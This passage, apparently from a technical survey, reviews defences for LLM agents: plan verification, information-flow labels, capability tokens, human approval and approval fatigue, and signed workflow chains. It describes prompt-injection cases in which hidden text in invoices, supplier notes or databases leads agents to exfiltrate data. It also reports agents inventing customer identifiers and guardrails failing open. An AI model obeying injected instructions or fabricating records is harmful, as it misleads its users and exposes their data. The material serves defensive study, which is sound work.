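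In household tasks, prompting the agent to reconsider reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37%. The agent completed 80.4% as many tasks as it did without monitoring. Dantas and colleagues describe 80.4% as the completion rate itself, which overstates how many tasks the agent finished. Halting the agent instead reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60% but left more tasks unfinished. In driving tests, ProbGuard warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead at a threshold that produced no false alarms, but a driver might get less warning.

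The accuracy of the predictions is limited by the chosen facts and the recordings. If the facts leave out how long the robot has been away, the chain will assign the same risk to the first minute and the ninth. Ray's argument about refusals also applies, because recordings of an unmonitored agent may not show how it behaves after a warning.

### Verifying a plan before execution

*Soteria* requires the agent to write a plan before it calls any tools. The plan consists of steps and the conditions for moving between them. In one example, the agent plans to look up a reservation, cancel it if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, and otherwise decline. The verification program Dafny checks each call's precondition and also confirms that the plan cannot get stuck and that every path through it obeys the policy.

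This plan fails because it omits a required check that the passenger has not already flown. The agent receives the reason and can repair the plan, with up to eight retries in the tests. It can also build plans from smaller ones that Dafny has already verified, such as a standard refund. With these smaller plans available, 65 of 68 plans passed, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

Checking a plan in advance helps with rules about what must happen later. One benchmark rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. When the agent proposes the write, a gate can't determine whether the read will follow, but the verifier can reject any plan that ends successfully without the read. The agent may still depart from its plan, so *Soteria* also checks for unmet obligations when the task ends, and a monitor checks every call before it runs. If the monitor refuses a call, the agent can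 look in the rest of the plan for another way forward.

The tests covered 207 tasks and four models, and no run broke the formal rules. With Claude Opus 4.6, the share of tasks completed without a violation was 88.0% for the airline and 90.4% for the retailer, compared with 56.0% and 46.5% for the best alternatives. Results were weaker on Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks with files and documents. The gate raised the share of tasks Opus completed without a violation from 11.6% to 18.6%, but lowered the total share it completed from 30.2% to 18.6%.

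Most of the gain in compliance came from the monitor. On airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, verifying the plans raised the share of runs without a violation from 74% to 80%. Adding the smaller plans didn't change that share, and adding the monitor raised it to 100%. A weakness of the zero-violation result is that the team corrected some rules and added others while auditing the results. Planning is expensive in conversations because the agent writes a new plan at each turn. An airline task cost between 1.7 and 6.7 times as much as with no gate, depending on the model.

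### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and carries them over to anything a program produces from that data. A confidentiality label records who may see the data, and an integrity label records whether it comes from a trusted source. If the finance agent combines the payroll file with a supplier's invoice, the result is confidential because of the payroll file and untrusted because of the invoice. The gate can then block an email that would send confidential data outside the company, or a payment whose details depend on untrusted text.

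Language models make this difficult because anything in the context can influence anything the model writes. The cautious solution is to give each new action the strictest labels of everything the model has read, but this leads to over-labelling. Once the finance agent has read a single invoice from outside, all its later actions count as untrusted, and the gate blocks every payment, including the one the director asked for. If the owner then exempts payments from the rule, the labels no longer protect them.

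FIDES, a design from researchers at Microsoft, reduces this problem by keeping some data out of the main model's context. The model can store an invoice under a name and pass it to a tool without reading it, so the model's context remains trusted. When the main model needs a fact from the invoice, a separate model with no tools reads the text and returns an answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no.

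CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, separates the work more strictly. One model turns the user's request into a short program before seeing any untrusted data. Another model, which cannot call tools, extracts values such as the amount and payee from documents. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks the policy before every tool call. A hidden instruction in an invoice can corrupt the extracted amount but cannot add a new step to the program. The design suits a request to pay an invoice better than a request to follow the instructions in an email, because in the second case the steps depend on untrusted text.

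A related check in *Soteria* requires data to come from a particular source. One of its airline rules allows a refund only if the amount derives from an earlier lookup of the reservation. To verify a plan, *Soteria* records which tool outputs contributed to each value.

A neural guardrail can also consider where an instruction came from, but it may do so unreliably. Ray tested this with 123 pairs of cases that had the same action and instruction, but the instruction came from the user in one case and from a tool's output in the other. A model with 3 billion parameters rated the unauthorised case, where the instruction came from a tool, as riskier in 56.1% of pairs, barely better than guessing. A model with 7 billion did so in 96.7%. If the system correctly labelled each instruction with its source, no model would have to judge where it came from.

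### Blocked actions and safe completion

The verifier-tax result in the survey by Dantas and colleagues comes from *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which tested two fairly small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on τ-bench's airline and retail tasks. Up to 94% of unsafe actions were blocked, but fewer than 5% of tasks were completed safely in most settings.

The first percentage, the interception rate, is the share of rule-breaking tool calls that the verifier stopped before they ran. It reached 94.1% for one model on retail tasks. This cannot be a share of episodes, as the paper's introduction describes it, because the paper lists at most 188 interventions in 345 retail episodes for that model with either version of the verifier. The second percentage, the safe success rate, is the share of all tasks in which the final database was correct and an audit found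 no violation at any point.

The table compares agents that had no verifier with agents whose verifier had the policy rules in its prompt.

| Model and tasks | Completed, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed safely, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
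| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

Safe completion was already close to zero without a verifier, and adding the verifier did not lower it in any setting. These figures therefore do not support the survey's claim that enforcement reduces safe completion. The study does show that this verifier did little to make agents complete tasks safely, and that agents used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens with it. Sah and colleagues use "verifier tax" for this extra computation and conversation, while the survey uses it for the gap between blocked actions and safe completion.

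The verifier was also a neural guardrail, not a symbolic check. The same language model planned, proposed and judged the actions, so it was likely to repeat its own mistakes. After three rejections in one turn, the system failed open and let the last proposal through. This happened in fewer than 1.5% of the episodes with a verifier, so it explains little of the result.

Most retail violations involved identifiers that the agent had made up or had not obtained from the system. In one case, a customer declined to give identifying details, and the agent entered "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The tool accepted these details, and the benchmark scored the task as a success. The agent had no verifier, so its behaviour cannot be explained by Dantas and colleagues' suggestion that agents invent identifiers because the verifier has blocked the legitimate route. Sah and colleagues propose having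 a program check that each identifier appeared in an earlier tool result. This would be a data-flow rule, but they did not test one.

Checks written in code have produced better results. Reddy and colleagues added four such checks to the τ²-Bench airline tools, which carry out any well-formed request even if the policy forbids it. With GPT-4o-mini, task success rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with three times as many runs found almost the same gain. The improvement was concentrated in the 26 tasks where a check refused a request, and success there rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. The share of tasks the agent completed five times out of five rose from 8% to 26%.

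A refusal helped in these tests because the forbidden action would have left the database in the wrong state. In one task, a customer gives false information to get a cancellation. Agents with the checks succeeded in all 16 attempts, while agents without them succeeded at most once in 16. The checks worked because the cancellation rule relied on the booking record. In another task, the agent kept getting the same refusal and never found a permitted solution.

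Nearly all the benefit came from the cancellation rule, whose 161 refusals were all correct. Only 2 of the baggage rule's 42 refusals were correct. On eight retail tasks, where the tools already enforce many of the rules, the success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8%. The drop was not statistically significant, and a programming error in the checks explains much of it.

These gains are consistent with those Hong and colleagues found with simple checks, and with the Agent-C and *Soteria* results. They do not directly contradict the figures from Sah and colleagues, because the studies count success differently. Reddy and colleagues judged each run by its final result, so an agent that skipped a required confirmation but made the right change would count as successful. Sah and colleagues would count the same run as an unsafe success.

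## Signed permissions and human approval of a specific action

Suppose the gate has accepted a transfer of 150 to a supplier. The bank still needs to know that the request it receives is for that transfer. It can check the request against a permission for that specific action, signed by either a program or a person.

### Access lists and capability tokens

Most organisations control access with lists that record who may use each resource. A bank's list for a company account, for example, might allow the finance agent to make payments. When a request arrives, the bank identifies the caller and looks for its entry. Alternatively, the agent can present a capability token with its request. The token is a signed, limited permission to perform a stated action on a stated resource.

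Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, describe access lists and capability tokens as two ways to store the same table of permissions, which has a row for each resource and a column for each user. An access list keeps a row at the resource, while capability tokens give each user the entries in their own column. They favour tokens for AI agents, which may exist only briefly and pass work to one another, because tokens are easier to scale and delegate.

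Tokens also help with the confused deputy problem. Norm Hardy's 1988 paper on the problem presented capabilities as the remedy. The intern can get the finance agent to pay a friend's invoice because the agent's entry in the list covers all its payments, whoever asks for them. If every payment needs its own token, the intern's request fails unless somebody with the right to approve it issues one.

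An owner can withdraw a permission more easily with a list than with a token. Deleting a list entry takes effect at the next request, but a token that an agent already has stays valid until it expires. Subramanian and Sengupta warn that revocation is extremely hard or even impossible if the service checks tokens without contacting anyone. The service can instead ask a server whether the token is still valid, but this delays every request. Subramanian and Sengupta accept that delay in most cases and also keep tokens short-lived.

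### A token for one transfer

A token for "transfer 150 to account A, once, within five minutes" could have these fields:

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Token number | 8841 | Lets the bank recognise a second use |
| Agent | The finance agent's public key | Ties the token to one agent |
| Action | Transfer | Excludes other operations |
| Source | Company account 7 | Fixes where the money comes from |
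| Recipient | Account A | Fixes where it goes |
| Amount | 150.00 euros | Fixes how much |
| Valid | 14:00 to 14:05 UTC | Limits how long a stolen or forgotten token is useful |
| Number of uses | 1 | Prevents replay |
| Signature | The gate's signature over all the other fields | Reveals any change to them |

The bank verifies the signature with the gate's public key and compares the fields with the request. To check the agent's identity, it sends the agent a random string to sign with the agent's private key. A separate module should do this signing, so that the key never enters the language model's context. The table shows which check stops each change.

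| What changes | Check that fails |
|---|---|
| The request is for 250 | Comparison of the amounts |
| The request names account B | Comparison of the recipients |
| Somebody edits the token to allow 250 or account B | The gate's signature |
| Another agent presents the token | Proof of the private key |
| The request arrives at 14:06 | Expiry time |
| The agent presents the token again at 14:03 | Record of used token numbers |

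Only the last check requires the bank to keep a record of earlier requests. The bank must store each used number until the token expires, and all its servers must share the record. Otherwise, each server could accept the same token once.

If the bank pays but its reply gets lost, an agent that retries with a single-use token would learn only that somebody has used it, if the system simply rejects second uses. In Biometric Update, Vuppala describes a better rule for access requests, which would also suit payments. When the same caller repeats an identical request, the system returns the original tracking number without creating a second request. A request that differs in any way needs a new confirmation.

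Developers can build much of this on OAuth, a family of standards that let one program act on a person's account in another. Vuppala recommends two of its extensions. Rich Authorization Requests let a program request permission for one action on one resource instead of a broad permission, and Token Exchange keeps the agent's identity separate from that of the employee it acts for. The organisation still has to decide what the employee may delegate.

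### Why the arguments need one form

Many designs store a digest of the arguments in the token instead of the arguments themselves. The bank computes its own digest of the request and compares the two. For this to work, the canonical encoding has to fix the format of numbers as well as the order of the fields, since "150", "150.0" and "150.00" have different digests.

*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) gives unusually detailed rules for the data that such a digest covers. The rules require rounding decimal numbers to six places, converting times to UTC in milliseconds, and sorting rows, columns and sets in a fixed order, so that two records with the same content always have the same digest.

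Giving two different actions the same digest is the opposite mistake, and it is more dangerous. If the rules treated account numbers as ordinary numbers, they would drop leading zeros, and accounts 0071 and 71 would have the same digest. A token for one would then work for the other. Missing fields can cause the same problem. If a request leaves out the currency, and the gate defaults to euros while the bank defaults to dollars, the digests match but the bank makes a payment that the gate never checked. The gate therefore has to fill in every default before it computes the digest.

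### AgentCap

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) requires a token for every tool call. The agent proposes a call and declares an intent, such as paying a bill. A policy engine issues the token only if it recognizes the tool, the policy allows the tool for that intent, and the agent already has any other permissions the policy requires. The engine also refuses a token that would complete a forbidden combination of permissions, such as access to sensitive data and the ability to send messages externally.

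The declared intent is weak evidence, because the agent's own model supplies it. The check on where important arguments come from protects better. The policy engine rejects a payment's recipient if the account number appears only in untrusted text, such as a document the agent has read, but accepts it if the user also gave the number. However, a new supplier's account number may appear only on its invoice, so a finance agent's first payment to that supplier would fail until somebody confirmed the number or added it to a trusted record.

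When the policy engine signs a token, it permanently fixes details including the agent, session, action, resource, intent, expiry time and number of calls allowed. The token's status can change at any moment, so a gateway in front of the tool checks live that the token has not expired or been revoked and that it has calls left. In the sample banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and allows one call.

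The signed fields do not include the amount or the recipient. The policy engine examines the recipient before issuing the token, but the gateway's listed checks cover only the action and a resource such as "bank account transfers". The gateway therefore relies on the software that passes the call along not to change the transfer after the engine checks it. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao assume that this software is trustworthy. Adding a digest of the call's arguments to the token would let the gateway detect such a change itself.

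AgentCap revokes tokens when an agent behaves suspiciously. Each agent starts with a trust score of 0.8, and every refusal or abnormal result multiplies it by 0.7. Three in a row reduce it to 0.56, then 0.392, then 0.274. The agent loses its permission to change anything after the second and all its permissions after the third. Honest mistakes count as well, so an agent that misreads the policy three times in a row loses all its permissions too.

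The tests used AgentDojo and InjecAgent, another benchmark for prompt injection. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded and the share of the users' own tasks that the agent completed while under attack.

| Benchmark and model | Attacks succeeded without AgentCap | Attacks succeeded with AgentCap | Tasks completed without AgentCap | Tasks completed with AgentCap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
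| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 73.6% | 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 75.7% | 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 74.1% | 62.2% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 73.0% | 65.4% |

When there was no attack, AgentCap lowered task completion by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points. Each figure comes from a single run. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote the policies themselves from the tool descriptions and the benchmarks' user tasks, then left them unchanged during the tests. A company can't list its users' tasks that completely in advance, so its policies might block more legitimate work.

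Some of the attacks that still succeeded were only meant to produce a misleading written answer, which a gate on tool calls cannot prevent. Others used arguments that the policy did not protect, or reached a protected argument through a field that nobody had labelled as untrusted. The median check took under 0.2 milliseconds, even for a token that had passed through three levels of delegation.

### Passing a permission to another agent

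An agent can delegate part of its permission to another agent in the same session by signing a new token. Suppose the parent token has action a, resource r, a budget of b calls, expiry time e and remaining depth d, which limits how many more times agents can pass the permission on. AgentCap accepts a child token with values a′, r′, b′, e′ and d′ only if:

- a′ = a and r′ = r
- b′ ≤ b
- e′ ≤ e
- d′ < d

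The gateway follows the chain of signatures from the child back to the token that the policy engine issued, and checks every link for these conditions and for revocation. No child can have more than its parent, so it can't have more than any earlier ancestor either. The depth falls at every step, so the chain has to end.

These conditions compare each child with its parent, but not with its siblings. Suppose a supervising agent has a token for three transfers and gives each of two workers a token for three transfers. Both tokens satisfy the rule, since 3 ≤ 3. If every token has its own counter, the workers can make six transfers between them, and the supervisor can still make three more. As with the transfers of 200, 200 and 150, each token is valid but the total is too high. The depth limit doesn't prevent this, because it restricts the length of a chain, not the number of children.

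Monetary budgets have the same weakness. Subramanian and Sengupta describe a travel agent that has $5,000 for a trip and gives $1,500 of it to a flight-booking agent. A rule that caps each child agent's budget at its parent's would also let the travel agent give $5,000 to the hotel agent and another $5,000 to the restaurant agent.

The gateway could fix this by deducting each child's budget from the parent's when the parent delegates. The supervisor with three transfers could then give two to one worker and one to the other, and would have none left. However, one worker may run out while the other has transfers it doesn't need. Alternatively, every transfer could count against one shared counter at the top of the chain. The workers could then split the three transfers in any proportion, but every gateway would have to check and update the same counter in one indivisible step.

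Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao describe neither remedy. They report that AgentCap stopped all nine attempts to extend a delegated permission or reuse it in an unrelated session. Two siblings overspending together is a different failure, so an operator who lets agents delegate should test for it separately.

### A permission that depends on the facts

Chen's design has a shared ledger and borrows the idea of a reserve from insurance. Before each action, the gate sets aside a cautious estimate of how much more loss the action could cause than a harmless default. For a large payment, the default is to write a draft for a person to approve. The "Authority Frontier" in the paper's subtitle measures how many consequential actions the gate releases at each level of total reserve.

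The process has three steps. In the "quote" step, the gate converts the action to its canonical form, reads the data it needs and estimates the reserve. In the "bind" step, it deducts the reserve from the shared budget and issues a token. If 100 remains and two agents each need a reserve of 80, only one gets a token. In the "commit" step, the component that carries out the action checks the token again.

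The token includes a digest of the data that the gate read for the quote. Suppose the gate issues a token at 14:00 after reading that a supplier's invoice is unpaid, and a colleague pays the invoice by hand at 14:02. At 14:03, the amount, recipient, agent and time still match the token, but the digest no longer matches because the invoice is now paid. The token is therefore void, and the gate must make a new quote or fall back on the harmless default. This addresses an old fault that Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández discuss, in which something changes between a check and the use of its result.

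The digest covers only what the gate read. If the gate did not read the supplier's bank details, a change to them would leave the token valid. If it read too much, harmless edits would void good tokens, as they did in He and Yu's broker. A short gap also remains between the last check and the payment. A database can lock its own records during that gap, but the company cannot lock an outside bank's records.

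Chen also proves a limit on the probability that total losses exceed the total reserve. If each of T actions has at most a probability of α/T of costing more than its reserve, the probability that the losses ever exceed the total reserve is at most α. For 100 actions and an α of 5%, each reserve must be large enough at least 99.95% of the time. The mathematics is simple and correct, but estimating such rare losses requires a lot of data. Chen leaves it to later work to test on fresh data whether the reserves meet this requirement.

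### Asking a person

Some payments are large enough that the owner wants a person to approve them. Vuppala points out that a confirmation means nothing if the agent can click the approve button itself, so the request should go to a device that the agent doesn't control. Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) is a standard for doing this. For a large transfer, the process could run as follows:

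1. The agent proposes the transfer, and the gate's policy requires a person's approval.
2. The gate sends the details directly to an identity server and waits.
3. The identity server sends a request to the approver's phone, with a text describing the transfer.
4. The approver reads the text and approves it with a passkey or a hardware key.
5. The identity server verifies the response and returns a token, and the gate releases the transfer if it matches.

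IBM describes a commercial version developed with the identity company Auth0 and Yubico, the maker of the YubiKey hardware key. IBM's agents propose actions, and a policy engine flags the risky ones. Auth0 then uses CIBA to send the approver a text such as "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X". For the riskiest actions, the approver must also touch a YubiKey. IBM claims that this proves a specific, verified person authorised the action, but gives no measurements to support this.

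A passkey is a private key stored on a phone, computer or hardware key. A service sends the device a fresh challenge, and the device signs it after a touch, a fingerprint or a PIN. The signature covers the challenge and the service's identity, not the text on the screen. To tie the signature to the transfer, the identity server has to compute the challenge from that text and the exact arguments, or keep a trustworthy record of which challenge belonged to which transfer. A YubiKey has no screen, so its owner relies on the phone or laptop to show the right text.

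Biometric Update's *Hypr and Proof bring human authorization controls to AI agent workflows* reports the vendors' claims about two more products. HYPR's AgentPass is a gateway that holds the company's credentials and limits each agent to tools that its human supervisor's role permits. The supervisor approves sensitive operations with a passkey. AgentPass can block traffic on macOS, but on Windows 11 it mainly reports what agents do, so an unapproved action there could still go ahead.

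Proof's x401 lets a website or service that receives an agent's request demand evidence that a person with a verified identity approved it. The agent shows the action to the user, who approves it with a biometric check, and a key in protected hardware signs the approved terms. The service can verify the signature itself. This protects the service, but the user also needs assurance that the key signs the same terms that appear on the screen. An agent under an attacker's influence cannot provide that assurance.

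### What the signature proves

If all this works, the signature proves that somebody used a particular key to approve a particular text. A touch alone does not identify the person, since anyone with the hardware key could have touched it. Requiring a PIN or fingerprint makes it less likely that a stranger gave the approval. The signature does not prove that the approver had the authority to decide. Vuppala's design checks that authority again just before the action, in case the approver has changed jobs.

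A signature cannot prove that the approver understood the text, or that the text described what the action would do. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give an example in which a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are allowed, and a signature on "send report.csv to the auditor" would be valid.

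Including a digest of the file in the approval would prevent the file from being swapped afterwards, but the approver still wouldn't know what it contains. Hossain and colleagues therefore track where each file's contents came from and show this to the approver. They tested the idea with 80 volunteers in groups of 20, and each group saw a different amount of information. Each volunteer decided whether to approve 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

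| What the group saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension questions answered correctly | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's restrictions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

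Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The statement of the combined effect reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. It made no difference when the violation depended on several linked steps, and people in each group approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests in those cases. Even with the best display, people approved about one unsafe request in four.

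The participants also had an advantage over real approvers because the statements they read were correct. In a separate test, the monitor that writes these statements detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and approvers are never shown the violations it misses. Hossain and colleagues also let the monitor block actions without human approval, which reduced the share of one agent's runs with an unsafe effect from 43.3% to 5.0%.

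Current products tend to show much less. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reviews approval designs and finds that most prompts in production are a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. Of the 290 reports it analyses, 31 involved an approval prompt that did not tell the user enough. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) concludes that human approval is meaningful only if the person can see what the agent is doing without relying on the agent's own account.

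### Approval fatigue

People who receive many requests tend to stop reading them, which researchers call approval fatigue. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, argues that past a certain point, sending more actions to a person makes a system less safe. Turan tested this with a simulated reviewer and 125 actions by coding agents, such as deleting files or installing software. The reviewer's probability of judging a dangerous action correctly is:

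r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

Here n is the number of requests so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 makes no mistakes in the first 25 requests, catches half of the dangerous actions by the 50th, and catches one in five from the 65th onwards. A language model scores each action's risk, and the system sends the riskier actions to the reviewer.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything |
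|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan says that this result follows from the assumed formula and is not a finding about real people. The percentages also depend on an unusual set of actions, two-thirds of which Turan labelled as needing approval or a block. In everyday work, where most requests are harmless, the best share to send to people could be far lower. The simulation is useful because it illustrates a drawback of cautious settings, which is that each routine request uses attention that reviewers may need later for a dangerous one. It also suggests that an attacker could benefit from a policy that sends too many requests to people.

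The largest measurement on real people comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which is about the company's coding agent. An outside vendor hired 1,053 testers for what looked like an ordinary coding study. In each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

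The decline fits Turan's idea, but Turan's reviewer is perfect when fresh, while more than 80% of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command even early on. Fatigue within a session therefore explains only a small part of the failures. Many testers may have already had the habit of clicking through prompts, or felt safe because the code and the computer were not their own. Hossain's volunteers did much better with a short description, refusing 45% of unsafe requests. However, reviewing was their only task and half of their requests were unsafe, whereas Anthropic's testers were busy with something else and saw one dangerous prompt.

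Anthropic compared the testers with "auto mode", in which a neural guardrail judges each action instead of the user. The guardrail blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). The testers refused only six of the 116 it allowed, so asking both would have raised the total to 943. Anthropic designed the comparison and was justifying a change to its own product, but the gap between the guardrail and the testers is so wide that it is hard to attribute to the choice of test.

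Code review offers evidence from ordinary work over a longer period. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code by AI agents in public projects, covering 11,429 reviews. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. The number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

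This pattern could mean that reviewers stopped looking carefully, or that the agents' code improved and needed fewer comments. The study has no measure of code quality that could show which explanation is right. Reviewers' median response time also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably more because of a growing queue than closer reading.

Developers who review code carefully do not seem to take the same care when approving actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents gave such approvals more often than others, so awareness of the danger is evidently not enough to ensure careful review. The results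 are self-reported, and the sample does not represent all developers.

Asking for approval too often can lead users to turn the prompts off altogether. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, which attributes its use to the hundreds of prompts users would otherwise face in a session. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions with its coding agent begin in a mode that skips permission checks.

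The obvious remedy is to ask people only about decisions that need their attention. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft has told US standards officials that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person. Symbolic checks can handle much of the rest. For example, enforcing the finance agent's daily limit needs no human judgment, and a gate can do it as reliably on the hundredth payment as on the first.

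An agent can also ask less often by having the user approve a whole plan at once. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests for single actions. They appear to read the plans, though they may often reject one because they want the work done differently, not because it is dangerous.

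## Workflows signed in advance

Weng and colleagues built Neural Cryptographic Services (NCS) to ensure that an agent carries out the whole plan a person approved and nothing else. An employee signs a list of steps before the work starts, and a gate then permits only tool calls that fit the current step. Unlike a single-action token, which covers one call, this signature covers the whole list.

Weng and colleagues use a quarterly financial report as their running example. One agent collects records from the ledger, payroll and tax databases and drafts the report. A member of staff reviews the draft, and another agent sends the approved version to two named recipients. In the attack they want to prevent, hidden text in the tax database ends up in the draft, gets past the reviewer and leads the sending agent to email company data to an outsider. The gate would block that email because it isn't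 on the signed list.

### Five modules

| Module | What it does | Authority over actions |
|---|---|---|
| Neural planner | Turns requests and released steps into proposed tool calls | None |
| Symbolic controller | Checks proposals against fixed rules, puts the work in order and dispatches approved calls | Decides, together with the verifier |
| Cryptographic engine | Checks signatures and digests | None of its own, but a failed check stops the work |
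| Verifier | Compares each proposed call with the current step | Can refuse any call |
| Runtime state | Stores the current step, the expected digest and the results of earlier checks | None, but the other modules rely on it |

Only the employee with the signing key can add a step to the list. Every module except the planner is in the trusted base, so a programming error in any of the other four could let a wrong call through. The planner never receives the signed data itself, only the plain instruction for one step after the other modules have verified it.

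### A hash chain for three steps

Suppose an accountant wants the finance agent to read the ledger, compute the total and send a report to the finance director. For each step, the accountant writes a template that names the tool, fixes some arguments and may leave slots for the agent to fill within stated limits.

Software then builds a chain of blocks, starting with the last step. Each block contains one template and the digest of the block that follows it. The digests in this table are invented and much shorter than real ones.

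| Part, in order of construction | Contents | Its own digest |
|---|---|---|
| Block 3 | "Send report to the finance director", then zeros to mark the end | c41e |
| Block 2 | "Compute total", then c41e | 7b09 |
| Block 1 | "Read ledger", then 7b09 | e5d2 |
| Head | e5d2, the length 3, and the accountant's signature over both | – |

NCS also puts a block with the original English instruction in front of the first step, which the table omits. With H as the hash function and ‖ meaning "followed by", the rule for each block is:

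block i = template i ‖ H(block i + 1)

The accountant signs only the head, but the signature protects all three steps. If somebody changes the recipient in block 3, block 3's digest is no longer c41e. To hide the change, they would have to put the new digest in block 2, which changes block 2's digest, and then put that new digest in block 1. The head would then need a different digest too, and the accountant's signature would no longer match it.

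| What somebody does to the chain | What the verifier finds | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the recipient in block 3 | Block 3's digest is not c41e | Steps 1 and 2 run, step 3 does not |
| Skips block 2 | It expects 7b09, but block 3 gives c41e | The work stops after step 1 |
| Swaps blocks 2 and 3 | The same mismatch | The work stops after step 1 |
| Adds a fourth block | Block 3 marks the end, and the signed length is 3 | The fourth step does not run |
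| Withholds block 3 | The chain has not reached its end | The work stays unfinished |

The verifier checks one block at a time, so it can detect a change in block 3 only after the first two steps have run, and NCS does not undo completed steps. This does no harm if step 1 only reads a ledger, but step 1 could also be a payment. Checking the whole chain before starting would avoid this problem, and in the tests that check took less than 1.2 milliseconds.

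*CONTINUITY* (2026), which also deals with signed chains, lists replay as a threat to them, along with reordering and truncation. The signed head in NCS contains a digest and a length, but no expiry time or single-use number. A signed payroll run could pass every check again the next day unless its template includes a date or the controller records which heads it has already accepted.

### Where stream signatures come from

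Gennaro and Rohatgi introduced this technique in 1997 for data such as digital video. *How to Sign Digital Streams* (2001), the journal version of their work, explains that a receiver must process a whole message before checking an ordinary signature, which doesn't work for someone who wants to start watching a film right away. The sender could sign a table of digests, but the related patent, *How to sign digital streams*, points out that a table with 50,000 entries would be about 800 kilobytes and delay the start. Putting each block's digest in the block before it avoids the need for a table.

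The sender must know the whole film in advance because the chain starts from the end. Lam's *Digital signatures for flows multicasts* notes that the method also needs reliable delivery, since each check depends on the earlier blocks. This is a drawback for video over a poor connection, but an agent should stop when a step is missing.

The chain helps little with a workflow of three or six steps, because the accountant could sign one short document listing every step and the gate could count through them. Weng and colleagues say that the chain avoids the prohibitive overhead of a signature for each step, but one signature check took only 0.54 milliseconds in their own tests, compared with several seconds for a language model's turn. A chain would be more useful for a long workflow that arrives in pieces.

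### Checking the head, then releasing one step at a time

NCS works in two phases. When the signed list arrives, the controller checks the signature on the head with the accountant's public key. If the signature is valid, the runtime state stores the length and the digest of the first block; otherwise, the session ends. At this point, no tool call has run and the planner has received no steps.

The modules then repeat the following process for each block:

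1. The engine computes the block's digest and compares it with the stored one. A mismatch ends the session.
2. The controller releases the block's template, which becomes the only active permission.
3. The planner proposes a tool call, filling in only the slots that the template declares.
4. The verifier checks the arguments against the template. If they fit, the call runs.
5. The runtime state stores the digest of the next block.

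If the arguments do not fit, the planner can try the same step again, but it cannot move on to the next one.

The verifier compares arguments in one of three ways. Account numbers and web addresses must match exactly. For an unordered collection, such as a list of recipients, it can ignore the order. For transaction records, it ignores the order but counts repetitions. If an invoice contained two separate charges of 50, a comparison that ignored repetitions would accept a version with only one.

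Weng and colleagues tested the two phases by tampering with a five-step workflow. They swapped two blocks, changed a byte in one, and added an unsigned block at the end. A version of NCS that checked only the head accepted all three changes, while a version that also checked each block detected them. The argument check is still necessary because detecting a bad block does not by itself stop the planner's calls from running.

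### The security claim

Weng and colleagues state their claim about the agent's actions as a limit on a probability:

Pr[the gate allows a, and a is not in L] ≤ negl(λ)

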